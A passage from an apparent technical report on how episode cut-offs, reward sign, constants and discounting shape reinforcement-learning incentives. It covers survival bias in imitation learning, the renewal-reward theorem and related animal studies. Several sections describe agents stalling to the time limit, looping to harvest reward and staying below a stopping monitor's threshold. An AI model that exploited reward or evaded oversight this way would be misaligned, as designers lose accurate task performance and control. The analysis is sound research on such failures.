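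Pardo and colleagues also tested uncorrected cut-offs in a task where the agent loses a point at each step. The agent had to cross a grid within 200 steps, learning partly from a stored buffer of past experience. Without the correction, a larger buffer made learning much worse, as earlier research had found. With the correction, the size of the buffer hardly mattered. They attribute the harm to old records of cut-offs, which become misleading as the agent improves because where time runs out depends on how it behaves. The negative reward probably adds to the harm, because a state looks better than it is when the algorithm wrongly assumes that no more points will be lost after it.

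The correction relies on reasonable value estimates for the states where episodes stop, and if every episode starts in the same place, the agent may never explore enough to form them. The correction also doesn't prevent stalling. For example, the earlier agent gets one point per step and a bonus of ten for finishing, and it waits until the last step to finish only because of the cut-off. With the correction and a discount factor of 0.99, it compares 11 points for finishing now with 100 for going on for ever, so it never finishes. The same happens at any discount factor above 10/11, or about 0.91.

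### What a constant does to the total

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in an episode of $T$ steps changes the total from $G$ to

$$G + cT.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward does not change the ranking of policies in a run of fixed length or in a task that never ends. In the never-ending task, it raises every policy's reward rate by $c$ and every discounted sum by $c/(1-\gamma)$. If the policy affects the episode length $T$, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

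In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid and receives −1 on every step until it arrives. The best policy is the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so every policy is equally good, including one that never reaches the goal. Adding 2 instead makes longer routes better. A four-step route earns 4 points, a ten-step detour earns 10, and an agent that never arrives collects a point per step without end.

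In the ball-tossing example, adding a constant $c$ to the reward for each toss makes the total $3+3c$ for sinking every ball and $5+6c$ for missing the third toss. These totals are equal at $c=-2/3$, so sinking every ball is best when the penalty is more than two-thirds of a point per toss. A later section covers such penalties as a remedy.

Naik and colleagues studied a technique that subtracts the average reward from every reward during learning. They intend it for tasks that never end, and warn that it can change the problem when episodes do end. In endless tasks, adding a constant to every reward is harmless in theory but can still disrupt learning. In one of their test problems, jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points arrive in a queue, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy was the same in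 all five versions, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across them, while Q-learning that subtracted the average behaved much the same in each. The constant inflates the estimates the algorithm must learn, and large estimates can hide the small differences between actions. Even without an added constant, the estimates in states the agent visited reached about 1,434 at a discount factor of 0.999, compared with 0.51 when the algorithm subtracted the average.

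### Agents that seek or avoid their own end

The sign of the reward matters because the end of an episode has a fixed value of zero. The agent should avoid the end if continuing is worth more than zero and seek it if continuing is worth less. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for a family of idealised agents. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical definition of a general learner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, which no computer could run exactly.

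The probabilities that AIXI's hypotheses give to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it makes no observations and takes no actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the chance of death on that step is 5 per cent. The researchers prove that every policy has the same value under this interpretation as it would have if death were an absorbing state with a reward of zero. The zero follows from the way the agent adds up reward, so nobody has to choose it.

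An agent that knows its true environment will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a value other than zero. If its rewards are always negative and a certainly and immediately lethal action is available, it will take that action. Subtracting 1 from every reward can move an agent from the first case to the second. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent can expect 0.9 on every step, its life is close to the best possible. After the subtraction, the same life gives −0.1 per step, and the agent does best to end it at once.

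These theorems cover certain death in a known environment, and Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently. They also show that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, lowers its estimate of the chance of death on its current course towards zero the longer it survives, whatever the true chance is. It may still expect death from actions it hasn't taken. When the ending rule is uncertain, an agent that judges the danger only from its own survival would underestimate the risk of an early end, and might pace itself too hard.

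### Learned rewards and the urge to loop

The sign of a reward can be harder to notice when the reward is learned than when a designer writes it by hand. In *adversarial imitation learning*, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and its reward comes from a second program called the *discriminator*. For each state and action, the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The reward rises with $D$, so the agent earns more by behaving like the expert. Two common formulas for the reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Neither formula gives any reward after the episode ends, so the agent has a reason to prolong the episode under the first and to cut it short under the second. Researchers call these tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

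*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates survival bias in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An imitator could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before going to the goal. The expert's recordings never include this return step, so the discriminator gives it $D=0$ and a reward of zero. The step from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping imitator's, so it gets $D=1/2$. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the imitator's, so it gets $D=2/3$.

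With natural logarithms, the step from state 1 to state 2 earns $-\ln(1/2) = 0.693$, and the step to the goal earns $-\ln(1/3) = 1.099$. At a discount factor of 0.99 the two routes are worth:

- expert: $0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 = 1.78$
- one loop, then the goal: $0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 = 2.44$

The loop earns more than the expert's route, although one of its steps earns nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms. The choice of base doesn't affect which route earns more, since changing it multiplies every reward by the same number. The expert's route would earn more only with a discount factor below about 0.73, and training normally uses one much closer to 1.

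If the rewards stayed fixed, looping forever would be worth 34.8. But the discriminator keeps learning, so once the imitator stopped reaching the goal, $D$ for that last step would climb towards 1 and the reward for finishing would rise. The example therefore describes one moment in training and doesn't prove that every imitator will end up looping.

A reward can encourage an agent to survive without containing any information about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at $D=1/2$, so that the agent received the same positive reward on every step, and gave it no recordings of the expert. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the agent reached scores of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is part of Hopper's task, so survival bias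 looked like successful imitation.

They fix this by adding an absorbing state to the end of each finished episode, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. Suppose that in the three-state task this reward is also 0.693 per step and the others stay the same. Finishing at once is then worth 69.7, compared with 69.0 for looping once first. The agent now gains by finishing because the absorbing state gives a reward on every later step, while the loop gives one only on every other step.

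Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. The agent learned from demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no repair, it failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, but with the repair it learned quickly.

### Tasks that can end in failure

Scoring the state after the end works less well when an episode can end in several ways. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that an agent may end the episode without completing the task and still collect the reward for ending. They also object that this fix requires changing the environment's software, which isn't always possible. They propose a *neutral* reward instead, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for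 steps that look like the expert's and negative for steps that don't.

They compare the formulas in an idealised case with a perfect discriminator. Under the positive formula, an expert step earns $R$ and any other step earns nothing. One step from the goal, the agent can finish for $R$, or it can stray and return for ever, earning $R$ on every second step. Straying pays at least as well if

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge 1,$$

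which holds for any discount factor from about 0.618 upwards. Under the neutral formula, each stray step costs $R$. At a discount factor of 0.99, straying for ever is then worth about $-0.5R$, compared with $R$ for finishing.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, but the agent succeeds only if it opened the red one first. In DistShift, touching lava also ends the episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in success.

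| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant negative, untrained discriminator | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents with the positive reward ran to the time limit in all five worlds, as survival bias predicts. Agents with the constant negative reward solved Empty without any information about the expert, because completing the task is the quickest way to end an episode there. In GoToDoor, agents with the negative reward had shorter episodes than those with the neutral reward but succeeded less often. Agents with a learned reward for the absorbing state opened the right door 26 per cent of the time, about the same as picking one of the four doors at random.

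The gap between positive rewards and the rest is too large to be chance, but the smaller gaps are less certain. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the difference between 97 and 93 per cent in GoToDoor is two or three episodes. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different training algorithm, so the weak results for that method may not carry over to the original.

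Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. The positive formula roughly matched the expert on all six tasks. The negative formula succeeded only on HalfCheetah and Reacher. The neutral one succeeded on those two, failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, and gave mixed results on BipedalWalker.

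The tasks are a better explanation. In Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, a fall or a bad posture ends the episode, so a bias towards survival helps the agent do what the expert does. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to their time limit, so the sign of the reward can't affect their length, and all eight formulas scored about the same on them. None of the six tasks gives the agent an incentive to avoid finishing, so they can't show how common survival bias is in tasks that end in success.

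Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed that the neutral formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps. An agent that can end the episode by falling then has a reason to fall. Jena and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this stage, because they assumed a perfect discriminator and an agent that could already follow the expert. The training algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, the neutral formula did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, another common algorithm. Positive rewards aren't sufficient either. One of Wang's formulas gave a reward of at least 1 on every step, however unlike the expert's it was, but it failed on Ant and did poorly on Walker2d. Wang suspects that this large constant reward drowned out the differences that the agent had to learn from.

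### Testing for both biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, includes a matched pair in which the sign of the reward determines the best behaviour. In both tasks the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave through an exit that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ it gains a point every step, so it should stay. In EarlyTerm− it loses a point every step, so it should leave as soon as it can. An algorithm with survival bias passes EarlyTerm+ and fails EarlyTerm−, and one with termination bias does the reverse. Both tasks are needed because one alone can't distinguish good imitation from a bias that happens to suit it.

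Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, on both tasks, with 15 random seeds each. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A researcher who tried only one implementation on one task could therefore have concluded that the algorithm works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

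One of the two implementations with survival bias comes from imitation, an open-source library. Its documentation has a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", about tasks whose episodes can end early. The same page acknowledges that designers like these tasks because ending an episode once its outcome is settled avoids spending training time on steps where the agent's actions no longer matter.

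Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from preferences between short clips of behaviour. Its results on the two tasks ranged from expert level to random, depending on the seed. The implementation compared clips of equal length without taking into account that some of them led to the exit. Every step in these tasks earns the same reward, so all the clips tied and the algorithm kept the reward set by its random starting values. Chance therefore decided whether the agent stayed or left, which is an extreme case of the undetermined constant that Knox and colleagues studied.

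## How can total reward and reward rate favour opposite behaviour?

Most of the agents described so far collect reward in only one episode. In practice, a new episode usually follows, because engineers return the robot to its starting point or a program loads the next game. An agent that maximises reward rate then has to compare one long, profitable episode with all the episodes it could have completed in the same time. The models and numbers here are original to this report unless attributed to a named work.

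### When a new episode follows

The agent from the earlier example can succeed at will. It earns $b=1$ point per step and a bonus of $R=10$ for a success, which ends the episode. Each episode is limited to 100 steps. In a single episode, the agent did best by waiting until the last step to succeed, which earned 110 points, compared with 11 for succeeding on the first step. In the repeated version, a new episode begins after each one, following a reset that takes $d=2$ steps and earns no points.

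An agent that finishes at once gets 11 points every three steps, or 3.67 per step, while one that waits gets 110 points every 102 steps, or 1.08 per step. Waiting therefore gives ten times as much reward per episode, but finishing at once gives more than three times as much over the same number of steps. Over 1,020 steps, the agent that finishes at once completes 340 episodes and earns 3,740 points, while the one that waits completes ten and earns 1,100.

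The general result is the *renewal-reward theorem*. If every episode starts afresh, so that nothing carries over from the last one, the long-run reward rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\mathbb{E}[L] + d},$$

where $G$ is the total reward of an episode and $L$ its length. Over a large number $N$ of episodes, the agent collects about $N\,\mathbb{E}[G]$ points in about $N(\mathbb{E}[L]+d)$ steps, and $N$ cancels. The theorem divides one average by another, which differs from averaging the rates of individual episodes. An agent that finishes at once in half its episodes and waits in the other half earns 121 points every 105 steps, or 1.15 per step. Averaging 3.67 and 1.08 would give 2.37, because it counts a three-step episode as heavily as one that takes 34 times as long.

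The same reversal appears for less skilled agents, whose maximum success rate is below 1. The table compares full effort throughout with the policy that earns the highest total reward, which idles until the last few steps.

| Ceiling $p_{\max}$ | Idle, then try: total | Idle, then try: rate | Full effort: total | Full effort: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1.08 | 11 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 107.5 | 1.07 | 12 | 3.00 |
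| 0.2 | 105.1 | 1.05 | 15 | 2.14 |

Under full effort, the clumsiest agent's failures give it the highest total reward. They also give it the lowest reward rate, because they delay the next bonus.

Whether finishing at once gives the higher rate depends on the bonus and the reset time. A policy that finishes on step $k$ has the rate

$$\rho(k) = \frac{bk + R}{k + d}.$$

One more step of delay adds $b$ to the top and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the ratio only if the ratio is currently below $b$. Multiplying out, $\rho(k)$ is above $b$ exactly when

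$$R > bd.$$

The step number $k$ drops out, so if finishing early is better on any step, it is better on every step. An agent that finishes gains $R$ and gives up $d$ steps that could each have given a reward of $b$, so here it gains 10 and gives up 2. If the agent's chance of success per step has a lower ceiling $p$, full effort earns $(b+pR)/(1+pd)$ per step, ignoring the time limit. This rate also rises with $p$ exactly when $R > bd$.

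A rate-maximiser can also have a reason to stall if resetting takes time. With a 20-step reset, finishing at once earns 11 points every 21 steps, or 0.52 per step, while waiting earns 110 every 120, or 0.92. The ball-tossing arm, whose run ends after three hits in a row, is even more sensitive to reset time. With an immediate restart or a one-step reset it should sink every ball, but with a two-step reset a deliberate miss earns 5 points in 8 steps, against 3 in 5 for sinking every ball. Under the monitor that stops an agent for reaching 90 successes in 100 steps, full success gives the higher rate if the reset takes at most 13 steps, and staying below the threshold does better if it takes longer.

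The longer the reset, the less the length of the episode matters, and the ranking by rate approaches the ranking by total. The model in which each success raises the risk of ending illustrates the whole range. There the agent succeeds with probability $p$, earns a point for each success, and faces an ending probability of $h(p) = 0.01 + 0.99p^2$ per step. With resets, its rate is

$$\rho = \frac{p}{1 + d\,h(p)}.$$

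With no reset time, the reward rate is $p$, so full effort is best however dangerous success is. Full effort is still best with a one-step reset. The best constant success rate then falls to 0.72 for a reset of two steps, 0.33 for ten and 0.14 for a hundred. As the reset time grows, it approaches 0.10, the best success rate for a single episode.

### What a step costs

Call the best attainable rate $\rho^*$. No policy can earn more than $\rho^*$ per step, so for every policy

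$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \rho^*\,(\mathbb{E}[L] + d) \le 0,$$

with equality for the best one. An agent that maximises reward rate therefore behaves like an agent that maximises total reward and pays $\rho^*$ for every step, including the steps it loses to resets. Economists call such a charge an *opportunity cost*, since it measures what the time could have earned elsewhere.

In the example with a two-step reset, the reward-rate criterion deducts 3.67 points for each step. Finishing at once brings 11 points and uses three steps, for a net of zero. Each step of delay then adds one point and deducts 3.67, so an agent that waits until step 100 ends each episode 264 points behind. The deduction has the same effect as a constant penalty per step, but its size depends on how much reward the best policy can get, not on a designer's choice, and the agent has to find that policy first.

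The agent can find the behaviour with the highest reward rate by trial and correction, valuing each step at the rate its current behaviour earns. Suppose it starts by always waiting, which earns 1.08 per step. Another step of waiting brings only one point, so finishing at once is better. Finishing at once earns 3.67 per step, and it is still the best choice when each step is valued at that rate, so the search stops. With a 20-step reset, finishing at once earns only 0.52 per step, so an agent that starts that way switches to waiting, which brings one point per step. The rate for waiting is 0.92, still less than one point, so the agent keeps waiting.

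The *average-reward Bellman equation* builds this charge into every decision:

$$h(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) - \rho^* + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Bigr].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. The relative value $h(s)$ compares how good different starting states are after subtracting the reward rate at each time step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the version of this equation for a fixed policy, and a learning rule that subtracts an estimate of the best rate from each reward.

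The example satisfies the equation. If the relative value of a working step is zero, the start of a reset has a value of −7.33, because the agent takes two unrewarded steps before the next episode and each subtracts the reward rate of 3.67. Finishing gives 11 − 3.67 − 7.33 = 0, while working on without finishing gives 1 − 3.67 + 0 = −2.67. The agent should therefore finish, and unlike when it maximised total reward, it doesn't need to know how many steps remain.

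In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov derived a similar rule, the *marginal value theorem*, for animals that feed in patches. Food in a patch becomes scarcer as the animal eats, and travelling to the next patch takes time. To maximise its intake per unit of time, the animal should leave when the patch yields less than the average rate for the whole habitat, travel included. Suppose a patch yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries in successive minutes and then nothing. If the next patch is two minutes away, a bird that leaves after three minutes gets 24 berries every five minutes, or 4.8 per minute. A fourth minute would add only four berries, so the bird should leave. If the next patch is twelve minutes away, the best rate is 1.76 per minute, and the bird should eat every berry before leaving. Travel time corresponds to the reset, and when it is long, the rate-maximiser behaves as if there were only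 one patch.

### What the rate leaves out

If two policies run for the same fixed time, total reward and reward rate always rank them the same way, since the rate is the total divided by the time. The rankings can differ in a single episode because the policy affects its length. They can also differ over an endless run because early rewards don't affect the long-run average.

Two parcel-sorting robots both settle at one parcel per step, one from the first step and the other after 50 idle steps. Both have a long-run reward rate of 1. After 1,000 steps their totals are 1,000 and 950, and the gap stays at 50 from then on, which is the difference in *bias* between the two policies. In the repeated-episode example, an agent that stalls in its first episode and finishes at once in every later one still has a long-run rate of 3.67, although it earns 110 points in its first 102 steps and would have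 earned 374 by finishing at once. An occasional stall therefore doesn't show that an agent is maximising something other than its rate.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of finer criteria for policies that the rate can't separate. It rests on an expansion of the discounted value when $\gamma$ is close to 1:

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + e(\gamma),$$

where $h(s)$ is now the bias itself and $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to nothing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so a patient enough agent puts the rate first and uses the bias to break ties. If the episode ends for good, the rate is zero and the bias equals the total reward.

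Policies can tie even on total reward, as in Dewanto and Gallagher's example of two policies that each collect two points before reaching a state that gives no further reward. The two have the same rate, total and bias, so only a finer criterion separates them. The most demanding criterion is *Blackwell optimality*, which requires a policy to be best from every state for every discount factor from some critical value up to 1. A task with finitely many states and actions always has such a policy.

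The expansion explains why two agents with the same high discount factor can behave in opposite ways. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that expects nothing after the episode values waiting until step 100 at 67.1 and finishing at once at 11. If it also counts the episodes that follow, each after a two-step reset, always waiting is worth 104.6 and always finishing is worth 370.4. The rate term contributes 366.7 of that 370.4.

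### Where discounting falls

Suppose first that nothing follows the episode. An agent that finishes now gets $b+R$. If it waits one step and then finishes, it gets $b + \gamma(b+R)$. Waiting is better when

$$R < \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is what the agent would get by continuing to work forever after the current step, discounted to the present. With $b=1$, it is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the agent postpones a bonus of 10. In the same task at $\gamma=0.9$, it is 9, so the agent takes the bonus immediately.

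If the agent also counts later episodes, its value at the start of an episode when it always finishes at once is

$$V = \frac{b+R}{1-\gamma^{d+1}},$$

because the next episode starts $d+1$ steps later. Waiting one step instead gives $b+\gamma V$. Comparing the two, finishing at once is best when

$$R > b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^d).$$

The sum is the discounted reward that the agent forgoes during the reset. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it approaches $bd$, the threshold for an agent that maximises reward rate. If the reset lasts forever, it becomes $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, the threshold for an agent that gets no reward after the episode ends. The table gives the bonus above which finishing at once is best when each step earns one point.

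| What follows the episode | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new episode after 2 lost steps | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A new episode after 20 lost steps | 7.9 | 18.0 | 20 |
| Nothing | 9 | 99 | no bonus is enough |

In the last column, the first two rows are for a rate-maximising agent and the last row is for a total-maximising one. A discounting agent that counts later episodes always has a lower threshold than the rate-maximiser, so in this model it can only err by finishing too early. For example, with 20 lost steps and a bonus of 10, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ finishes at once and earns 0.52 per step, when it could have earned 0.92. An agent that ignores later episodes can err by stalling too long. With a two-step reset and a bonus of 5, it stalls even at $\gamma=0.9$, although finishing at once would double its rate.

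Designers decide whether later episodes count by choosing the discount factor at the reset. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) shows that repeated episodes can be written as one continuing task, in which the agent moves from the goal straight back to the start and the discount factor for that move is zero. The agent learns the same values as it would in separate episodes. The zero is part of the objective, so replacing it with an ordinary discount factor can change the best policy even if the environment stays the same.

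A simulated taxi in White's paper illustrates the effect. The taxi loses a point for most moves and a little more for turning, and it loses twice as much for turning with a passenger on board. When the discount factor at the pick-up was zero, the taxi's best route had the fewest turns before the pick-up but left it facing the wrong way for the rest of the journey, and its total was −8. When the factor was 0.1, the taxi took account of the second leg, and its total was −7.7.

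White also tried attaching the zero to the pick-up square whenever the passenger was on board, so that driving back into the square cut off all future penalties in the taxi's values. The taxi picked up the passenger and then drove in and out of the square indefinitely. Delivering the passenger would have ended the penalties for good, but because of the misplaced zero, the taxi's values put the loss from returning to the square at 2.6 points, less than the loss from delivery.

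### The dispute over discounting

Some researchers object to any discounting in tasks that never end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that the usual definition of the best discounted policy fails in large problems. That definition requires a policy to do at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy always exists if an agent can store a separate choice for each state. In large problems, agents have to use *function approximation*, a compact formula such as a neural network that can't represent every possible policy. The agent then usually can't represent the ideal policy, and needs to find the best of the policies it can represent.

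Often no policy is best under this definition. For example, suppose a warehouse robot must use one speed setting in all conditions. A fast setting has the higher discounted value when the robot starts in an empty aisle, and a slow one does when it starts in a crowded aisle. Neither is better from both states, so the definition can't rank them. This problem doesn't arise in episodic tasks, because total reward gives each policy a single number.

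To get a single number for an endless task, one can average the discounted values over states, but then one must choose how much each state counts. Counting only the starting states, as Naik and colleagues point out, gives too much weight to the beginning of a run that never ends, and the agent may never see those states again. The natural alternative is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it under its own policy. The result is

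$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v^\gamma_\pi(s) = \rho(\pi),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, $v^\gamma_\pi(s)$ is its discounted value from there, and $\rho(\pi)$ is its reward rate. This holds for every discount factor below 1. Each reward counts once from the step on which it arrives, $\gamma$ times from the step before, $\gamma^2$ times from the step before that, and so on, which adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every reward alike.

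We can check this with the agent that finishes at once, whose rewards repeat as 11, 0, 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the values at the three points of the cycle are 40.6, 32.9 and 36.5, which average 36.7. Multiplying by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives 3.67, the agent's reward rate. At $\gamma=0.5$, the values are 12.6, 3.1 and 6.3, which average 7.33, and multiplying by 0.5 again gives 3.67. When policies are judged by this average, the discount factor does not affect which one is best.

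Ordinary discounted algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state, which may not be the action that maximises the reward rate. Naik and colleagues give the example of a state with two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 immediately and one that gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes return to the choice after five steps, and the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth. The routes then average 0.2 and 0.4 per step. A discounted agent compares 1 with $2\gamma^4$, so it takes the route with the lower rate whenever its discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.84.

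Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ far enough solves the problem in theory, since a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the rate. Naik and colleagues argue that this is difficult in practice because most algorithms become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and how high it must be depends on features of the environment that the agent doesn't know. They accept that discounting may be useful as a tunable setting inside an algorithm, but reject it as a definition of the goal.

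White's paper had already reported a practical difficulty of this kind. A constant discount factor on the taxi's endless run corresponds to an average-reward goal, so in theory it should have led to the better route. It led to a worse one because of numerical imprecision, as small differences in turning penalties got lost in long sums. Subtracting the average reward, as *Reward Centering* does, partly solves this problem because it removes the large term $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ from the expansion above and leaves the small differences between states.

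Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but they give discounting more credit. Its theory works however the states are connected, while average-reward methods usually have to assume that every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. Each discounted update also shrinks the largest error in the value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the estimates are guaranteed to converge. The basic average-reward update has no such guarantee. A lower discount factor also makes learning less noisy because it shortens the period over which rewards matter. They describe other ways to get each of these advantages, such as cutting training runs short to reduce noise.

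Their experiments confirm that the discount factor is hard to set. The critical discount factor was about 0.83 on a grid-navigation task with repeated episodes. Higher values slowed learning, and lower ones led to worse policies. The critical value also changed with the number of states and the size of a reward, even within one family of tasks.

Dewanto and Gallagher argue that average reward is closer than a discounted sum to how researchers measure success, since researchers usually report total reward over test runs of fixed length. But when the agent can end a run early, selecting agents by mean total reward per run would favour those that stall, since waiting scores 110 on that measure and finishing at once scores 11.

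Dewanto and Gallagher also compared two ways of training on tasks that end at a goal. In one, the task ended in a permanent state that gave no reward, and the agent maximised total reward. In the other, a reset started a new episode, and the agent maximised average reward. Both reached the same performance, but the version with the reset got there faster. Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that the two versions have the same best policy. This holds in their grid task, where the agent loses a point per move until it reaches the goal, so the quickest route gives both the best total and the best rate, but it does not hold in general. The agent with a point per step and a bonus of 10 meets their stated conditions, because its time limit guarantees that every episode ends. With a one-step reset, it maximises its rate by finishing at once (5.5 per step, against 1.09 for waiting until the last step),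 but maximises its total by waiting. Switching a task from one version to the other can therefore reverse the incentive to prolong an episode.

Recent theory on average reward, including the two 2026 papers on sample complexity mentioned earlier, concerns how quickly an agent can learn a good policy. The designer still chooses whether a task should count reward per episode or per step.

### Animals that give up reward now for more later

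Animals in experiments also face choices between immediate and long-run reward. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, trained 26 rats to tell apart two kinds of object on a screen. A rat licked a central port to start a trial, looked at the object for as long as it wanted, then licked left or right to answer. A correct answer earned water, and a wrong one led to a time-out. Looking longer made answers more accurate but left time for fewer trials, so each level of skill had a best response time.

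Once trained, 15 of the 26 rats collected more than 99 per cent of the reward rate that their skill allowed, according to a standard model of such decisions. Early in training they responded far too slowly to maximise the immediate rate. One representative rat at first earned over 20 per cent less than the maximum, and the average across all the rats followed the same pattern.

Masís and colleagues explain the slowness as an investment in learning. In their model, a beginner who is right about half the time earns at a rate of roughly

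$$\frac{1/2}{t + D},$$

where $t$ is the time spent deciding and $D$ is the rest of the trial. The speed of learning is proportional to $t/(t+D)$. If $D$ is four seconds, for instance, raising the decision time from half a second to two seconds cuts the reward rate by a quarter and triples the speed of learning. In simulations, a policy that always maximised the immediate rate started well but ended with less total reward than three policies that started slowly.

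Researchers gave 12 trained rats a new pair of objects to test whether responding slowly causes faster learning. Seven were allowed to respond only more slowly than their earlier average, and five only more quickly. The slow group learned faster. Its reward rate was lower at first but overtook the fast group's about halfway through, and its total reward tended to be higher by the end. With so few animals and only a trend in the totals, the experiment supports the claim about learning better than the claim about total reward.

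In another experiment, 16 rats saw new objects that they could learn to tell apart, and eight saw objects that were transparent or nearly so. The rats that could learn slowed down for many sessions and then returned to their usual speed. The others slowed down briefly in the first half of the first session and then became faster than before, which is the best way to earn rewards by guessing. A fixed habit of slowing down for anything new would not produce this difference. Nor would slowing down after errors, since the rats with transparent objects kept making errors.

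In the group with visible objects, the four rats that slowed down most earned more total reward than the four that slowed down least. The rats chose their own speed, so a difference in ability or motivation could explain part of the gap. The conclusion that rats approximately maximise total reward also doesn't imply that they calculate the maximum. In the simulations, two simple policies earned 99 per cent of the total that a perfectly informed policy earned, so a rat could come close without that calculation.

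The rats' slow answers were more accurate and didn't make the sessions longer, so the rats were not pacing. They gave up some of their current reward rate to raise it later. Over a fixed period, the policy with the highest total reward also has the highest average rate, so the conflict here is between maximising reward over a short period and over a long one.

*Optimal response vigor and choice under non-stationary outcome values* (Dezfouli, Balleine and Nock, 2018) models a related problem, in which an animal presses a lever for food during a session that ends regardless of what it does. Food becomes less valuable as the animal fills up, and the effort penalty rises with the square of the rate at which it earns food. The animal maximises the total value of the food minus the total effort penalty over the session.

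If the animal knows how long the session lasts, the best rate of pressing is constant, even though each pellet is worth less than the one before. Uneven pressing takes more effort to earn the same amount of food. Earning 60 pellets in 30 minutes at a steady two per minute takes 30 × 2² = 120 units of effort, while earning three per minute for the first half and one per minute for the second takes 150. Real animals instead press fastest soon after the session starts and then slow down, and researchers had commonly attributed this to the animals filling up.

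The model reproduces the decline only if the animal is also unsure when the session will end. An animal that has already waited a long time may infer that it is in a long session. In Dezfouli and colleagues' illustration, it expects a 60-minute session at the start, a 110-minute one after 15 minutes and a 160-minute one after 30. Because it seems to have more time, it can earn its food more slowly. The model also needs the food to lose value, because otherwise the best rate would stay constant despite the uncertainty.

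Another explanation is that animals discount delayed food, and that a hungry animal at the start of a session loses more by waiting. Dezfouli and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. One group of animals would have sessions of exactly 30 minutes, and the other would have sessions that averaged 30 minutes but could end at any time. Their model predicts that the second group would start faster and slow down more sharply, while the discounting explanation predicts no such difference. Their model also implies that the decline should shrink with practice, as animals learn how long sessions last. The decline shrank with training in some existing experiments but grew in others.

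## Have trained agents been seen to prolong episodes or fail on purpose?

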